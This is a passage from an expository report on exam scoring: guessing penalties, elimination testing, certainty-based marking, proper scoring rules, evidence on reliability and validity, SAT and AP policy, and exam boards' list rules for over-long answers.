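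Penalties did not harm women in one study published in 2016. Economists randomly assigned students to versions of an exam that differed in which questions carried a penalty. Women outscored men on both parts, and by more on the part with penalties. Risk aversion affected how students answered but not their overall scores. High-ability students did relatively better under the penalty, and were more likely to be women. These results are compatible with the evidence that women omit more questions, because omitting a question lowers a candidate's expected score only slightly when their chance of being right is just above the break-even probability.

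Comparing scores alone can mislead. *Evidence of gender bias in True-False-Abstain medical examinations* looked at the 15 exams with the largest gender differences in a set of medical exams. Women abstained on 3% more items, men had 3% more right answers, and the proportion of wrong answers did not differ significantly. The study attributes the men's lead to the women's abstentions. But if the men had only been guessing on those extra items, about half of their guesses should have been wrong. Either the women withheld answers they knew, or the men knew more in these exams, which the researchers had selected for their large gaps.

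Gender gaps can also arise without a penalty. *Gender gaps in Mathematics and Language* compared Chilean twins of different sexes on a school test without personal consequences and on the competitive PSU two years later. Men's lead in mathematics grew, and women's lead in language turned into a deficit, while the gap in school grades did not change. Competitive pressure may explain part of that shift. *A study of gender-specific differences in online platform in medical education*, a recent French paper, found that female students scored lower on multiple-choice assessments. It mentions omission under a penalty as one possible cause, but also cites evidence that men do relatively better on multiple-choice questions and women on written-answer questions.

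### Attitudes to risk and ambiguity

In October 2018, Leite-Mendes and colleagues had 233 third-year medical students at the University of Porto complete questionnaires on their attitude to risk, their general tolerance of ambiguity and their aversion to ambiguity in medicine. Ambiguity here means that the information about a risk is unreliable or inadequate, as with a screening test whose value experts dispute. The researchers compared the answers with the students' results from two exams the previous June, immunology (taken by 172 of them) and microbiology (taken by 157). Each exam had 100 true-false items and was scored as the number right minus the number wrong.

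Students left an average of 37 items blank in immunology and 36 in microbiology. Of the items they answered, they got about 84% right in immunology and 67% in microbiology. Both figures are well above the break-even probability of 50%, as expected if many students answered only when they felt fairly sure.

Attitude to risk, general tolerance of ambiguity and gender showed no association with the number of right, wrong or blank answers in either exam. Aversion to ambiguity in medicine was associated with results in the immunology exam, where students with middling scores on this scale gave the most right answers and left the fewest blanks. After adjustment for age, gender and earlier grades, a student ten points from the middle of the scale could expect about 15 fewer right answers than one in the middle.

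This is weak evidence of an effect of personality. Leite-Mendes and colleagues had expected students who disliked ambiguity to omit more, but not those at the opposite extreme. They examined three scales, three types of response and two exams, so a single curved pattern could have arisen by chance. It did not clearly recur in microbiology, which they attribute to that exam being difficult and poor at separating strong students from weak ones. Both exams also had unpenalised questions, some worth several times more, and students may have left true-false items blank to save time for those. The researchers nevertheless advise against formula scoring, partly because an error that repeatedly affects the same students, unlike luck, does not average out over many exams.

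### The case for rewarding restraint

Defenders of penalties can reply that knowing the limits of one's knowledge is a skill worth testing. A doctor who is unsure of a dose should look it up or ask a colleague, and an exam that rewards guessing trains the opposite habit. Leite-Mendes and colleagues describe this as a second purpose of formula scoring, besides removing luck. Under number-right scoring, medical students answer nearly every question whether or not they know the answer, so the exam gives them no practice in saying "I don't know". On this view, a student who is 55% sure of an answer and leaves the question blank has not necessarily made a mistake.

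Leite-Mendes and colleagues object to a guessing penalty because doctors often have to act on incomplete information, and it discourages students from using what they partly know. They are right that some medical decisions can't wait for better information, but others can.

The standard penalty also serves this purpose badly. On a five-option item, students gain on average by answering whenever they are more than 20% sure, far less certainty than a patient would want from a doctor. To make students omit unless they are at least 80% sure, an examiner would have to deduct four marks for each error. Even then, a blank would look the same whether the student had no idea or was 75% sure. To find out how sure students are, an examiner needs an answer format that lets students state their certainty.

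### Elimination testing

In elimination testing, candidates mark the options they believe are wrong. Someone who is certain of the answer eliminates all the others, while someone torn between two options leaves both unmarked. KU Leuven in Belgium developed a version in which students label every option "possible" or "impossible". According to the University of Antwerp, KU Leuven did not want to use Ghent University's method of counting right answers and raising the pass mark, because that method encourages students to guess when they have no idea.

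In traditional scoring, each wrong option that a candidate eliminates earns 1/(k − 1) of a mark, and eliminating the right answer costs a full mark. An adapted method devised by Arnold and Arnold pays less for partial knowledge. In the version used at Leuven, a candidate who keeps the right answer among j options earns (k − j)/(j(k − 1)), and one who eliminates it loses 1/(k − 1), however many options remain. For a five-option item, the marks are:

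| Options kept | Traditional, right answer kept | Traditional, right answer eliminated | Adapted, right answer kept | Adapted, right answer eliminated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | −0.25 | 1 | −0.25 |
| 2 | 0.75 | −0.50 | 0.38 | −0.25 |
| 3 | 0.50 | −0.75 | 0.17 | −0.25 |
| 4 | 0.25 | −1 | 0.06 | −0.25 |
| 5 | 0 | – | 0 | – |

Under the adapted marking, a student who rules out some options but keeps the right answer earns the average mark that guessing among the remaining options would earn under the standard formula. A student torn between two options can take 0.38 of a mark for certain instead of guessing for the same average. This should help students who dislike risk.

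The adapted method removes the need to gamble, but candidates who care only about their average score still have no reason to admit doubt. Suppose a student facing a five-option question thinks one option is 60% likely and another 40%. Keeping both earns 0.38, while keeping only the likelier one earns 0.5 on average. The expected mark is (kp̄ − 1)/(k − 1), where k is the number of options and p̄ is the average probability of those kept. Adding a less likely option lowers p̄, so keeping only the likeliest is always at least as good.

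Traditional scoring rewards a student for admitting uncertainty between two options. Keeping both earns 0.75, while choosing one earns 0.5 on average. Eliminating an option raises the expected score only if that option's chance of being right is below 1/k. The disadvantage is that the extra credit raises scores, so an examiner who adopts the method must write a harder exam or raise the pass mark.

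Both methods give some credit to a medical student who has failed to rule out a dangerous treatment, and students and teachers at Leuven objected to this. Under the adapted method, a student who expresses doubt always earns less than half a mark on the item, so nobody can pass on partial knowledge alone.

Vanderoost and colleagues compared the adapted method with negative marking in real exams taken by 683 medical students at KU Leuven in 2016. A year group of 347 students had elimination testing in paediatrics and negative marking in gynaecology, and another group of 336 had the reverse. Paediatrics had 40 five-option questions and gynaecology had 80. Because each group used both methods, a difference that appeared in both courses was unlikely to come from differences between the groups.

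The scoring method had no significant effect on scores in either course after adjustment for grade average, gender and exam date. Students used the new form of answer to express doubt on 15% to 19% of questions. The share of questions left blank fell by about 5 percentage points on average, and the share with a single chosen answer fell by about 11 points.

Whether women left more questions blank than men depended on the course. In paediatrics, the numbers were similar. At the first gynaecology sitting, women left an average of 8.4 questions blank under negative marking and men left 6.6. In the group that used elimination testing, women left 2.6 blank and men left 2.8.

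Vanderoost and colleagues interpret the fall in single answers as a sign that students guessed less. That is plausible, but cautious students may instead have kept a second option when they were almost sure of the first. No student answered the same question under both methods, so we cannot tell from the data which happened. If caution was the cause, personality still affected scores, but less visibly.

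Students also favoured elimination testing less than the study's conclusion implies. Vanderoost and colleagues write that students preferred it, but average agreement with that statement was 3.16 on a five-point scale, not significantly different from the neutral value of 3. Students reported more stress under negative marking than under elimination testing (3.63 against 3.10), yet were neutral when asked directly whether negative marking would cause them more stress. They agreed strongly (4.40) that elimination testing took longer. Only about 27% of the students answered the questionnaire.

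*Negatively-Marked MCQ Assessments That Reward Partial Knowledge Do Not Introduce Gender Bias* (Bond, Bodger and colleagues, 2013) had earlier compared traditional elimination scoring with negative marking. Each of the 176 students answered every question in both ways. They scored higher and were more satisfied with elimination scoring, and the researchers found no gender bias. But the test was voluntary and did not count towards a grade, so the students had less to lose by guessing.

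### Certainty-based marking and honest confidence

Certainty-based marking asks candidates to choose an answer and state how sure they are of it. The usual version has three levels:

| Certainty level | Mark if right | Mark if wrong | Best level if the chance of being right is |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | below 67% |
| 2 | 2 | −2 | 67% to 80% |
| 3 | 3 | −6 | above 80% |

An omission scores nothing. If a candidate's chance of being right is p, the three levels score p, 4p − 2 and 9p − 6 on average. Level 2 scores more than level 1 when p is above 2/3, and level 3 scores more than level 2 when p is above 4/5. A candidate who is 70% sure can expect 0.7 marks at level 1, 0.8 at level 2 and 0.3 at level 3.

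This scheme doesn't deter blind guessing, because a wrong answer at level 1 loses no marks. A candidate who guesses on a five-option item can expect a fifth of a mark, while one who knows the answer and claims level 3 gets three marks. The scheme does penalise both overconfidence and underconfidence. A candidate who is 70% sure but claims level 3 scores on average half a mark less than at the best level for that certainty, and one who is 95% sure but stays at level 1 scores 1.6 marks less.

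Massengill and Shuford (1966), in *A Logical Analysis of Guessing*, derived the best strategies for candidates under six scoring procedures. Bickel (2010), in *Scoring Rules and Decision Analysis Education*, describes multiple-choice exams in decision analysis courses where students assign a probability to every option. The examiner then needs a scoring formula that gives students no reason to misstate those probabilities. Bickel (2009), in *Experiential Learning and Strictly Proper Scoring Rules*, calls a formula strictly proper if students get their highest expected score only by reporting their true beliefs.

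A formula that sets the mark equal to the probability the student gave to the right answer fails this test, because it rewards exaggeration. A student who believes that one option is 60% likely and another 40% expects 0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52 marks from reporting this honestly, but 0.6 marks from claiming to be certain of the first option.

Decision Science News gives the formulas for three well-known rules that avoid the problem. Under the quadratic rule, a student who reports probabilities r₁ to rₖ scores 2rᵢ − Σrⱼ², where rᵢ is the probability given to the right answer. If the student's true beliefs are p₁ to pₖ, the expected score is

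Σpⱼ² − Σ(pⱼ − rⱼ)²

The student's report does not affect the first term. The second is zero if every reported probability matches the student's belief, and any mismatch lowers the score. A student who is evenly torn between two options is guaranteed 0.5 by reporting 50% for each. Reporting 100% for one of them instead scores 1 or −1 with equal probability, which averages zero.

The logarithmic rule gives ln(rᵢ), the natural logarithm of the probability assigned to the right answer. It penalizes false certainty much more heavily, because the score falls without limit as that probability approaches zero. An examiner who uses it has to set a minimum probability or accept that one answer can outweigh all the others. The spherical rule divides rᵢ by the square root of Σrⱼ².

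Certainty-based marking applies the same principle more coarsely. Candidates do best by choosing the level that matches how sure they are, but someone who is 81% sure and someone who is 99% sure should both choose level 3, so the examiner learns only which band they are in. The penalty in formula scoring is coarser still, because it gives candidates a reason to reveal only whether their best answer is above the break-even probability.

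All these rules reward honesty in candidates who want the highest average score, but candidates who dislike risk still have a reason to understate their confidence. A candidate who is 85% sure can expect 1.65 marks at level 3 and 1.4 at level 2, but an error loses six marks at level 3 and only two at level 2. A cautious candidate may therefore choose level 2 and score lower on average than a bolder one with the same knowledge.

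## Whether guessing penalties improve measurement

A guessing penalty takes some of the luck out of exam scores but lets candidates' caution affect them. Whether that makes a better test depends partly on what the examiner needs. The examiner may need reliability, meaning that a second, similar test would put the candidates in much the same order, or validity, which for most exams means that scores reflect knowledge. In a pass-fail exam, the examiner ultimately needs the right candidates to pass.

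A guessing penalty can raise reliability without raising validity, because a candidate who is cautious on one test will probably be cautious on the next. Suppose that differences in knowledge account for 100 units of the variance in number-right scores and luck accounts for 50. Reliability is the share of the variance that would recur on a second test, which is 100/150, or 0.67. Now suppose that a penalty cuts the luck to 35 units but adds 15 units because some candidates omit more answers than others with the same knowledge. Reliability rises to 115/150, or 0.77, but knowledge still accounts for only 100 of the 150 units, so the scores measure it no better than before.

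### Reliability

Researchers disagreed about guessing penalties from the start. *Procedures in employment psychology* reports that two early studies found right-minus-wrong scores less reliable than a count of right answers. But Wood found them more valid in four out of five exams with more than fifty items.

*The Correction for Guessing* (Diamond and Evans, 1973) reviewed the research up to then. Frary calls the review comprehensive and says it found a wide range of seemingly contradictory results, from studies with various methodological flaws. In 1988 Frary concluded that correcting for guessing had no consistent advantages or disadvantages, and that both were generally minimal. This is unsurprising if few candidates know nothing about many items, or if those who know nothing guess anyway. *Random Guessing, Correction for Guessing, and Reliability of Multiple-Choice Test Scores* (1977)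 discusses why reliability often fell when test makers gave instructions about a correction.

In the Maastricht experiment, where students went back and answered their "don't know" items, scores were more reliable with the penalty. *The effect of a 'don't know' option on test scores* (Muijtjens and colleagues, 1999) reported a reliability of 0.72 for formula scoring and 0.66 for number-right scoring on one test, and 0.74 and 0.66 on the other. By the Spearman–Brown formula, which predicts how reliability changes with test length, the number-right tests would have needed about 32% and 47% more items to match the reliability of formula scoring. When the researchers kept only the items closest to the core of the course, the gaps narrowed to 0.81 against 0.77 and 0.75 against 0.70, equivalent to slightly under 30% more items in each case.

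Cecilio-Fernandes, Medema and colleagues (2017), in *Comparison of formula and number-right scoring in undergraduate medical training*, found the opposite. They tested 298 second-, third- and fourth-year students from four Dutch medical schools, using 200 questions from old progress tests split into two matched sets of 100. Progress tests cover the whole medical curriculum, and students take them repeatedly as they advance. One group of 153 students had a penalty and a "don't know" option on the first set and number-right scoring on the second. For the other 145, the scoring rules were swapped. All the students had already taken at least five tests of each kind.

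The analysis used the Rasch model, in which a student's chance of answering correctly depends only on the gap between the student's ability and the question's difficulty. On the first set, reliability was 0.80 under number-right scoring and 0.73 under the penalty. On the second, it was 0.82 and 0.77. The researchers also counted dysfunctional questions, such as those where students who chose a wrong answer had higher average ability than students who chose the right one. They found 12 under number-right scoring and 36 under the penalty.

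That comparison is weaker evidence against the penalty than it seems. In 17 of the 36 questions, the only fault was that students who answered wrongly were more able than those who chose "don't know". This need not be a defect in the question, since more able students may attempt more questions. The fault also cannot occur under number-right scoring, which has no "don't know" option.

The researchers then dropped the dysfunctional questions before calculating reliability. If each test lost only its own, the number-right tests had 94 questions left and the penalised tests had 84 and 80. Shorter tests are less reliable, and adjusting for length with the Spearman–Brown formula would shrink the gaps from 0.07 and 0.05 to about 0.05 and 0.02, leaving number-right scoring modestly ahead. The version of the Rasch model used for the penalised tests also treated wrong, "don't know" and right as ordered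 steps instead of using the marks themselves, so its reliability figures do not exactly describe ordinary formula scores.

The two Dutch experiments may have had different results partly because they used different items. The Maastricht tests were true-false, where a blind guess adds four times as much variance to a formula score as on a five-option item. The progress-test questions had two to five options, so guessing added less variance for the penalty to remove. For the number-right score, the Maastricht students also answered items they had just skipped. If they made little effort the second time, those answers would have been more random than in a normal number-right exam.

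### Validity

We can't observe what a candidate knows directly, so the evidence on validity is indirect. Some of it comes from items that candidates leave blank to avoid a penalty, because their scores then miss anything they know about those items. The Maastricht students lost about three percentage points this way. Cross and Frary also found that candidates did better than chance on items they had first omitted, and that the gain was related to personality. In 1984, William Angoff and William Schrader compared large, equivalent groups of candidates and concluded that there was no reason to expect candidates to do better than chance on such items. Albanese reanalysed their results and estimated above-chance success in one phase of the study. All three results are in Frary's annotated bibliography, and together they suggest a bias that is usually small and sometimes too small to detect.

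Researchers can also compare test scores with another measure of ability. Andrà and Magnano summarise two 1975 papers by Kansup and Hakstian, who found that formula-scoring methods needed special training and considerably more testing time. When the tests took the same time, the methods did not significantly improve reliability or validity, and validity fell significantly on a test of mathematical reasoning. The scores also reflected an "additional trait" largely unrelated to the abilities the researchers wanted to measure. However, the two papers covered several ways of crediting partial knowledge, so their results do not isolate the effect of the standard formula.

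In some experiments, test makers set the mark for each option using data on how earlier candidates had responded, which made scores more reliable but less valid. Researchers suspected that the marks reflected candidates' tendency to leave questions blank. Reilly (1972), in *Empirical Option Weighting With a Correction for Guessing*, therefore added a correction for guessing to the procedure and tested it on data from the Graduate Record Examinations (GRE), an American test for postgraduate admission. Reliability rose by less than it had without the correction, as one would expect if part of the earlier gain had come from this tendency.

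A penalty can also affect which topics a score covers. Frary points out that if test-takers who decide slowly never reach important material at the end of a test, their scores don't reflect what they know about it.

The case for a penalty assumes that candidates guess at random without one. Andrà and Magnano's models of the Turin entrance tests help check this assumption, because giving every candidate a minimum 25% chance of success should improve the estimates if candidates guess systematically and worsen them if they don't. The test instructions neither encouraged nor discouraged guessing.

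| Test | Students | Items in the pool | Reliability without a guessing floor | Reliability with a 25% floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, 2004 | 500 | 86 | 0.954 | 0.944 |
| Mathematics, 2005 | 409 | 58 | 0.930 | 0.915 |
| Italian vocabulary and grammar, 2004–07 | 500 | 150 | 0.957 | 0.979 |

Andrà and Magnano conclude that guessing is not a primary concern in mathematics tests like these, where candidates have to work something out. But the differences are small, and they could not run a proper statistical test of which model fitted better. Students who failed were only advised to attend extra tutorials, so they had little reason to try for every mark. Weak students might also have guessed but scored below 25% on some items because the wrong options were designed to attract them. The safer conclusion is that examiners shouldn't assume blind guessing is common without checking the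 test in question.

Some defenders of penalties argue that a medical exam should measure restraint as well as knowledge. But Cecilio-Fernandes and colleagues cite a 2016 study in which students in later years were more likely than first-years to guess and get a question wrong. One would expect the opposite if years of practice with the "don't know" option had taught students to recognise their limits.

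### Weighing luck against caution

Direr (2025), in *Efficient Scoring of Multiple-Choice tests*, uses a model to look for the marks that minimise the average squared difference between a candidate's score and true ability. This measure includes both the scatter caused by lucky guesses and the bias caused by omissions. The simulated candidates dislike losses, so they answer less often than they would if they were maximising their expected score.

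Neither of the usual rules, number-right and formula scoring, does well by this standard. In *How to score a multiple choice test?*, a summary of the working-paper version, the Paris School of Economics reports that a test using either rule would need about 30% more items on average to match the best rule. Both rules set the wrong mark for an omission, which should be positive on a short test. Encouraging candidates to answer everything, as number-right scoring does, is efficient only for tests of more than about 80 items. In this model, candidates' dislike of losses generally improves the estimates, because they need a smaller reward to omit an answer.

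Budescu and Bo also modelled loss-averse candidates and reached nearly the opposite conclusion. In their model, any penalty harms both candidates, who always lose more than they should, and test makers, whose estimates it biases. *Empirical Option Weights for Multiple-Choice Items* notes that researchers with similar models have sometimes reached opposite conclusions about the best size of penalty. This may be partly because they judge penalties by different standards. A rule that adds a little bias but removes a lot of luck can look good when both effects are counted, even though it looks bad on bias alone.

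### Who passes

When an exam is used only to decide who passes, a change in scores matters only if it moves someone across the pass mark. In *Effects of Test Length and Scoring Methods on Pass or Fail Classification*, Pink, Meisel and colleagues (2026) simulated exams of up to 300 five-option items under number-right, formula and right-minus-wrong scoring. Each candidate had a fixed chance, k, of knowing the answer to an item and otherwise guessed among all five options, never leaving an item blank, so the chance of a right answer was k + (1 − k)/5. The researchers counted a candidate as deserving to pass if k was at least 0.5, and set each pass mark at the average score expected at k = 0.5.

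All three rules passed the same candidates at every test length and for every mix of ability the researchers tried. This is because the scores are linearly related when there are no blanks. On a 100-item test, a candidate with 60 right answers scores 60 under number-right scoring, 60 − 40/4 = 50 under the formula and 60 − 40 = 20 under right-minus-wrong scoring. Replacing a wrong answer with a right one adds 1, 1.25 or 2 marks. If the pass marks are 60, 50 and 20, a candidate needs at least 60 right answers to pass under each rule.

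The rules differ if the examiner changes the scoring and forgets to change the pass mark. The table shows what happens on a 100-item test when the pass mark stays at 60%:

| Scoring rule | Pass mark equivalent to k = 0.5 | Right answers needed at a 60% pass mark | Value of k that this represents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number right | 60% | 60 | 0.50 |
| Standard formula | 50% | 68 | 0.60 |
| Right minus wrong | 20% | 80 | 0.75 |

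A penalty can then seem to raise standards by keeping guessers out, when the examiner has merely raised the pass mark.

A longer test did improve decisions in the simulation. With candidates spread evenly over all values of k, 24 items were enough to classify 90% of them correctly, and 94 were enough for 95%. With more candidates near the borderline, 90% accuracy took 71 items, and 300 items were barely enough for 95%. Pink and colleagues warn that these figures depend on the model and are not recommended exam lengths.

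Candidates close to the pass-fail line remained hard to classify. After 100 items, 24% of those with k = 0.45 passed and 17% of those with k = 0.55 failed. After 300 items, the figures were still 9% and 7%. Classifying a candidate with k = 0.45 correctly 95% of the time would take 402 items, compared with 17 for a candidate with k = 0.25.

Pink and colleagues say that their findings challenge the common assumption that penalties make pass-fail decisions more accurate, but the findings do so only when every candidate answers every question. Frary had called the linear relationship "fairly well known, though of little practical importance", because candidates almost always omit some answers on penalised tests. A penalty matters mainly when it changes what candidates do, and the simulation holds behaviour fixed. Pink and colleagues state this limit clearly and accept that changes in behaviour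 could outweigh all the effects in their model.

A change in how candidates answer can make the pass/fail decision better or worse. Suppose a candidate knows 52 of 100 answers and has no idea about the rest. Under the formula, with a pass mark of 50, this candidate is certain to pass by leaving the other 48 blank. Under number-right scoring, with a pass mark of 60, the same candidate must guess at least eight more answers correctly, and fails 23% of the time. A candidate who knows only 48 answers and leaves the rest blank is certain to fail under the formula. Under number-right scoring, that candidate can guess and has about a one-in-three chance of passing. The penalty makes the right decision more likely in both cases.

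Suppose a cautious candidate knows 46 answers and has narrowed another 24 items to two options each. Answering those 24 would raise the expected formula score to 55, but a candidate who leaves them blank scores 46 and fails. Under number-right scoring, the same candidate answers every item, gets 64 right on average and will usually pass. Whether the penalty improves the pass list as a whole therefore depends on how many candidates of each kind are near the pass mark, which the simulation cannot show.

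According to the *Selected Annotated Bibliography on The SAT* by FairTest, a group that campaigns against the misuse of standardised tests, Albanese showed in a 1988 article that leaving questions blank could substantially lower scores on tests like the SAT, the American college admission test. Albanese speculated that excessive caution might lose a candidate a college place or a National Merit scholarship.

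Dropping the penalty doesn't guarantee that candidates will answer every question. In 1984, shortly after the GRE adopted number-right scoring, only 44% of candidates answered them all, according to Andrà and Magnano. About 3,000 people, or 5%, left 20 or more blank.

Pink and colleagues mention that legal rules in some countries restrict scoring methods that allow a negative mark on a single item, and the law may therefore decide whether examiners there can use them. They name no statute and cite a 2014 German expert report on writing multiple-choice questions that will stand up in court, so this is thin evidence about what the law forbids. A ban on negative marks alone would still let an examiner give a fraction of a mark for each item left blank.

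### Why AP and the SAT dropped the penalty

The College Board, the American organisation that runs the SAT, also runs the Advanced Placement (AP) exams, which test college-level courses taught in high schools. *College Board changes scoring of AP exams* (Nicholson, 2010) reported that the board announced a scoring change on 16 August 2010, and that all earlier AP exams had used formula scoring. The College Board (2010) explained in a revised scoring worksheet that from May 2011 the multiple-choice score would depend only on the number of right answers.

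The board said it adopted number-right scoring because the growing programme needed more versions of each exam for candidates around the world, and this method made it simpler to keep those versions comparable. It did not argue that the method measured knowledge better, and its notice, reproduced in Diamond Bar High School's *Changes In Advanced Placement Exams Announced*, describes both methods as valid. The board also told students that the exams would become neither easier nor harder, because it would continue to set the points needed for each grade from the results of college students who tried the questions. Pink and colleagues assume this kind of calibration.

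In *A Study of Alternative Methods for Equating Rights Scores to Formula Scores*, Angoff and Schrader (1981) investigated whether the SAT and the GMAT, a business school admission test, could move to number-right scoring without changing what a given score meant.

The SAT kept its penalty for longer. In 2015, shortly before the rule ended, it still took off a quarter of a point for each wrong answer (WTOP, *5 Ways to Update Your Guessing Strategy on the New SAT*). When the College Board announced a redesigned test without the deduction, Education Week (2014) reported that the aim was to remove some of the strategy from test-taking. That reason does concern measurement, because an admission test isn't meant to assess skill at deciding when to guess. Chile's university heads gave a similar reason for ending their penalty.

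According to the College Board's *How Are Scores Calculated?*, the current digital SAT is scored with a statistical model based on which questions a student got right, how difficult they were and how likely it is that the pattern of answers came from guessing. Two students with the same number of right answers can therefore receive different scores. The board still tells most students that it is better to guess than to leave a blank, especially if they can rule out an option or two. The scoring adjusts for guessing afterwards, so students don't have to decide whether an answer is worth the risk.

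Penalties have lasted longer in some other exams. Andrà and Magnano wrote in 2011 that Italian tests used for competitive selection invariably had one. Cecilio-Fernandes and colleagues described formula scoring in 2017 as uncommon except in medical progress tests. At the time, about 10,000 students took each sitting of the Dutch progress test, which deducted between a quarter of a mark and a full mark for a wrong answer, depending on the number of options. Its 200 questions are set at the level of a graduating doctor, but students in every year sit it, so a first-year has no basis for answering many of them. Frary thought a penalty worth considering in this situation, provided the test maker could show a meaningful gain in reliability and validity and had checked how many candidates it harmed.

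## List rules for candidates who give too many answers

On short-answer questions, exam boards rarely deduct marks for every error, as a guessing penalty does. They usually apply a list rule only when a candidate gives more answers than the question asked for. Some boards use a cancelling list rule, under which wrong answers in an over-long list remove credit earned by right ones. Others use a first-n list rule, under which examiners mark only the first n answers if the question asks for n.

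There is much less evidence on these rules than on guessing penalties. The boards set them out in instructions to examiners and advice to schools, but these documents do not report how often candidates give too many answers or whether the rules change what candidates write. The incentives described below are therefore inferred from the rules rather than from observations of candidates.

### Rules that cancel marks

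In AQA's *GCSE Biology 8461/2H Paper 2 Higher Tier Mark scheme* (2022), the general principle is "right + wrong = wrong". It applies when a question asks for a set number of answers and the student gives extra ones. Each error then cancels a right answer, and if there are at least as many errors as marks available, the student scores nothing. AQA illustrates the rule with two questions:

| Question | Student's answer | Marks |
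|---|---|---|
| What is the pH of an acidic solution? (1 mark) | green, 5 | 0 |
| | red, 5 | 1 |
| | red, 8 | 0 |
| Name two magnetic materials. (2 marks) | iron, steel, tin | 1 |
| | cobalt, nickel, nail | 2 |

AQA treats "red" and "nail" as neutral responses, which examiners neither credit nor penalise. Universal indicator turns red in a strong acid, so "red" fits an acidic solution even though it isn't a pH. The indicator turns green in a neutral solution, so "green" is an error and cancels the correct answer, 5. AQA's *A-level Biology 7402/3 Paper 3 Mark scheme* (2025) contains the GCSE rule in almost the same words.

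Ireland's State Examinations Commission, which runs the country's school-leaving exam, has a similar rule. Under the State Examinations Commission's *Leaving Certificate 2025 Marking Scheme Higher Level Biology* (2025), a surplus wrong answer cancels the marks for a correct one. If a candidate is asked what reinforces the walls of xylem vessels and writes "chitin, lignin", the wrong answer, chitin, cancels the 4 marks for lignin. Another example asks for the four elements always present in protein, at 3 marks each:

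| Candidate's answer | Marks out of 12 |
|---|---|
| carbon, hydrogen, oxygen, calcium | 9 |
| carbon, hydrogen, oxygen, nitrogen, calcium | 9 |
| carbon, hydrogen, oxygen, calcium, aluminium | 6 |

This rule covers only the first of the paper's three sections. In the other two, a wrong addition cancels a right answer only where the examiners accept only a specific word or term. The scheme marks each of those answers with an asterisk.

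The Welsh board WJEC deducts a mark for every answer beyond the number requested, whether the extra answer is right or wrong. One example in WJEC's *Understanding assessment instructions (rubric)* asks for three prime numbers between 1 and 10. A candidate who gives 2, 3, 4 and 5 has three right answers but one too many, and scores 3 − 1 = 2. A candidate who gives 2, 3, 5 and 7 scores 4 − 1 = 3, which is full marks, because WJEC counts all four right answers before deducting the mark.

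The Irish and Welsh rules look different but lead to the same scores. Suppose that a question wants n answers at one mark each, and a candidate gives r right answers and w wrong ones, more than n in all. The list has r + w − n surplus answers, so WJEC's score is

r − (r + w − n) = n − w

or zero if that is negative. The Irish examples fit the same formula. With one wrong element in a list of five, the candidate gets credit for 4 − 1 = 3 elements, and with two wrong, for 4 − 2 = 2. AQA's examples fit it too, although AQA's wording leaves some other cases open. Once the list is longer than the question wanted, the score depends only on how many answers are wrong.

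WJEC makes this deduction only when the possible answers form a small, fixed set. When many different answers could be right, as in a question that asks for three reasons, its examiners use hits-only marking, crediting right answers up to the maximum and deducting nothing. The distinction makes sense because a candidate who doesn't know what a prime number is can easily write down every number from 1 to 10. Hits-only marking would give that list full marks, whereas WJEC's deduction reduces it to zero. Listing every plausible reason for something is harder, but a candidate who gives ten reasons, three of them right, still gets full marks.

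The cancelling rules are milder than the rule in the key features problem described earlier, where one answer too many reduces the score to zero. Under WJEC's rule, an extra answer can remove at most one mark.

### Rules that count only the first answers

For short answers, OCR, another English board, tells examiners to read from left to right, line by line, until they have considered the required number of answers, and to leave the rest unmarked. OCR's *Mark scheme operating in a local business environment* applies much the same approach to longer answers, such as descriptions of three factors. OCR (2022) also gave the short-answer instructions to its A-level history examiners.

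To apply this rule, an examiner has to decide where one answer ends and the next begins. OCR asks examiners to judge whether a second response on a line develops the first or is a separate answer. Suppose a question asks for two ways a firm could cut costs, and a candidate writes "employ fewer staff, smaller wage bill" on the first line and "move to cheaper premises" on the second. The examiner marks both lines if the first reads as one developed answer, but doesn't mark the second line if the first reads as two answers.

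The most detailed version is in Cambridge University Press & Assessment's *Cambridge IGCSE (9–1) Co-ordinated Sciences 0973/03 Paper 3 Theory (Core) Mark Scheme* (2022), a specimen for an international exam at about GCSE level. When a question asks for n answers, a wrong answer earns nothing but still counts towards the n. Answers listed in the mark scheme as ones to ignore do not count. After the first n answers, examiners may ignore anything else, including incorrect science, unless it contradicts an answer that would otherwise earn credit. Examiners therefore have to read the whole response, so this rule saves them less work than OCR's.

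The Royal College of Physicians and Surgeons of Canada also marks only the first answers in its thoracic surgery exam, but it may give partial marks for some of them. The best order for a candidate then depends on how many marks each answer would earn and how likely it is to be right. An answer with a 60% chance of earning a full mark should come before one that is certain to earn half a mark.

One board can use both kinds of rule. AQA's *Mark scheme* (2024) for GCSE psychology covers a question in which students fill in a table about types of memory. If a student writes more than one answer in a box, examiners mark only the first. A student who takes both psychology and biology with AQA can therefore lose a mark in biology for a surplus answer that examiners would ignore in this psychology question.

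### The same answers under each rule

Suppose a question asks for two magnetic materials. Two candidates give the same three answers in different orders, and one of those answers, tin, is wrong.

| Rule | "iron, steel, tin" | "tin, iron, steel" |
|---|---|---|
| Hits-only marking | 2 | 2 |
| Cancelling list rule | 1 | 1 |
| First-n list rule | 2 | 1 |

Tin has no effect under hits-only marking, while a cancelling rule removes one mark for it wherever it appears. Under a first-n rule, tin does no harm in third place, but in first place it pushes steel out of the two answers that count.

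The first-n rule therefore gives different marks to two candidates who may know the same things. This is reasonable if candidates put the answers they are surest of first, because the order is then some evidence of what they know, but less so if they write answers as they come to mind.

Under either kind of rule, a candidate who has already given the n answers requested can't gain by adding another at the end. Under a first-n rule, the examiner doesn't mark the extra answer, so the score stays the same. Under a cancelling rule, the score is n − w, where w is the number of wrong answers. An extra right answer therefore leaves the score unchanged, while an extra wrong answer lowers it by one mark unless the score is already zero.

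Candidates also can't repair a mistake by adding a right answer. "Iron, tin" and "iron, tin, steel" both score 1 under either kind of rule. To get the second mark, the candidate has to cross out tin.

For any list, a first-n rule gives at least as many marks as the n − w formula. Both subtract the number of errors from n, but the first-n rule counts only errors among the first n answers. Hits-only marking gives at least as many marks as either, because it counts right answers wherever they appear.

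The candidate from the start of this report, who was sure of iron and had no idea about copper, steel, tin, aluminium and nickel, shows how much these differences matter. The table gives the average score if the candidate writes iron first and then adds other metals at random:

| Answers given | Hits-only | First-n | Cancelling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| 3 | 1.7 | 1.4 | 0.8 |
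| 4 | 1.9 | 1.4 | 0.3 |
| 5 | 2 | 1.4 | 0 |
| 6 | 2 | 1.4 | 0 |

Under all three rules, the candidate gains 0.4 marks on average by guessing a second metal. List rules remove only the advantage of giving more answers than the question asks for. Everyone can still fill the available places without risk, so these rules should avoid most of the problems that guessing penalties cause for cautious candidates.

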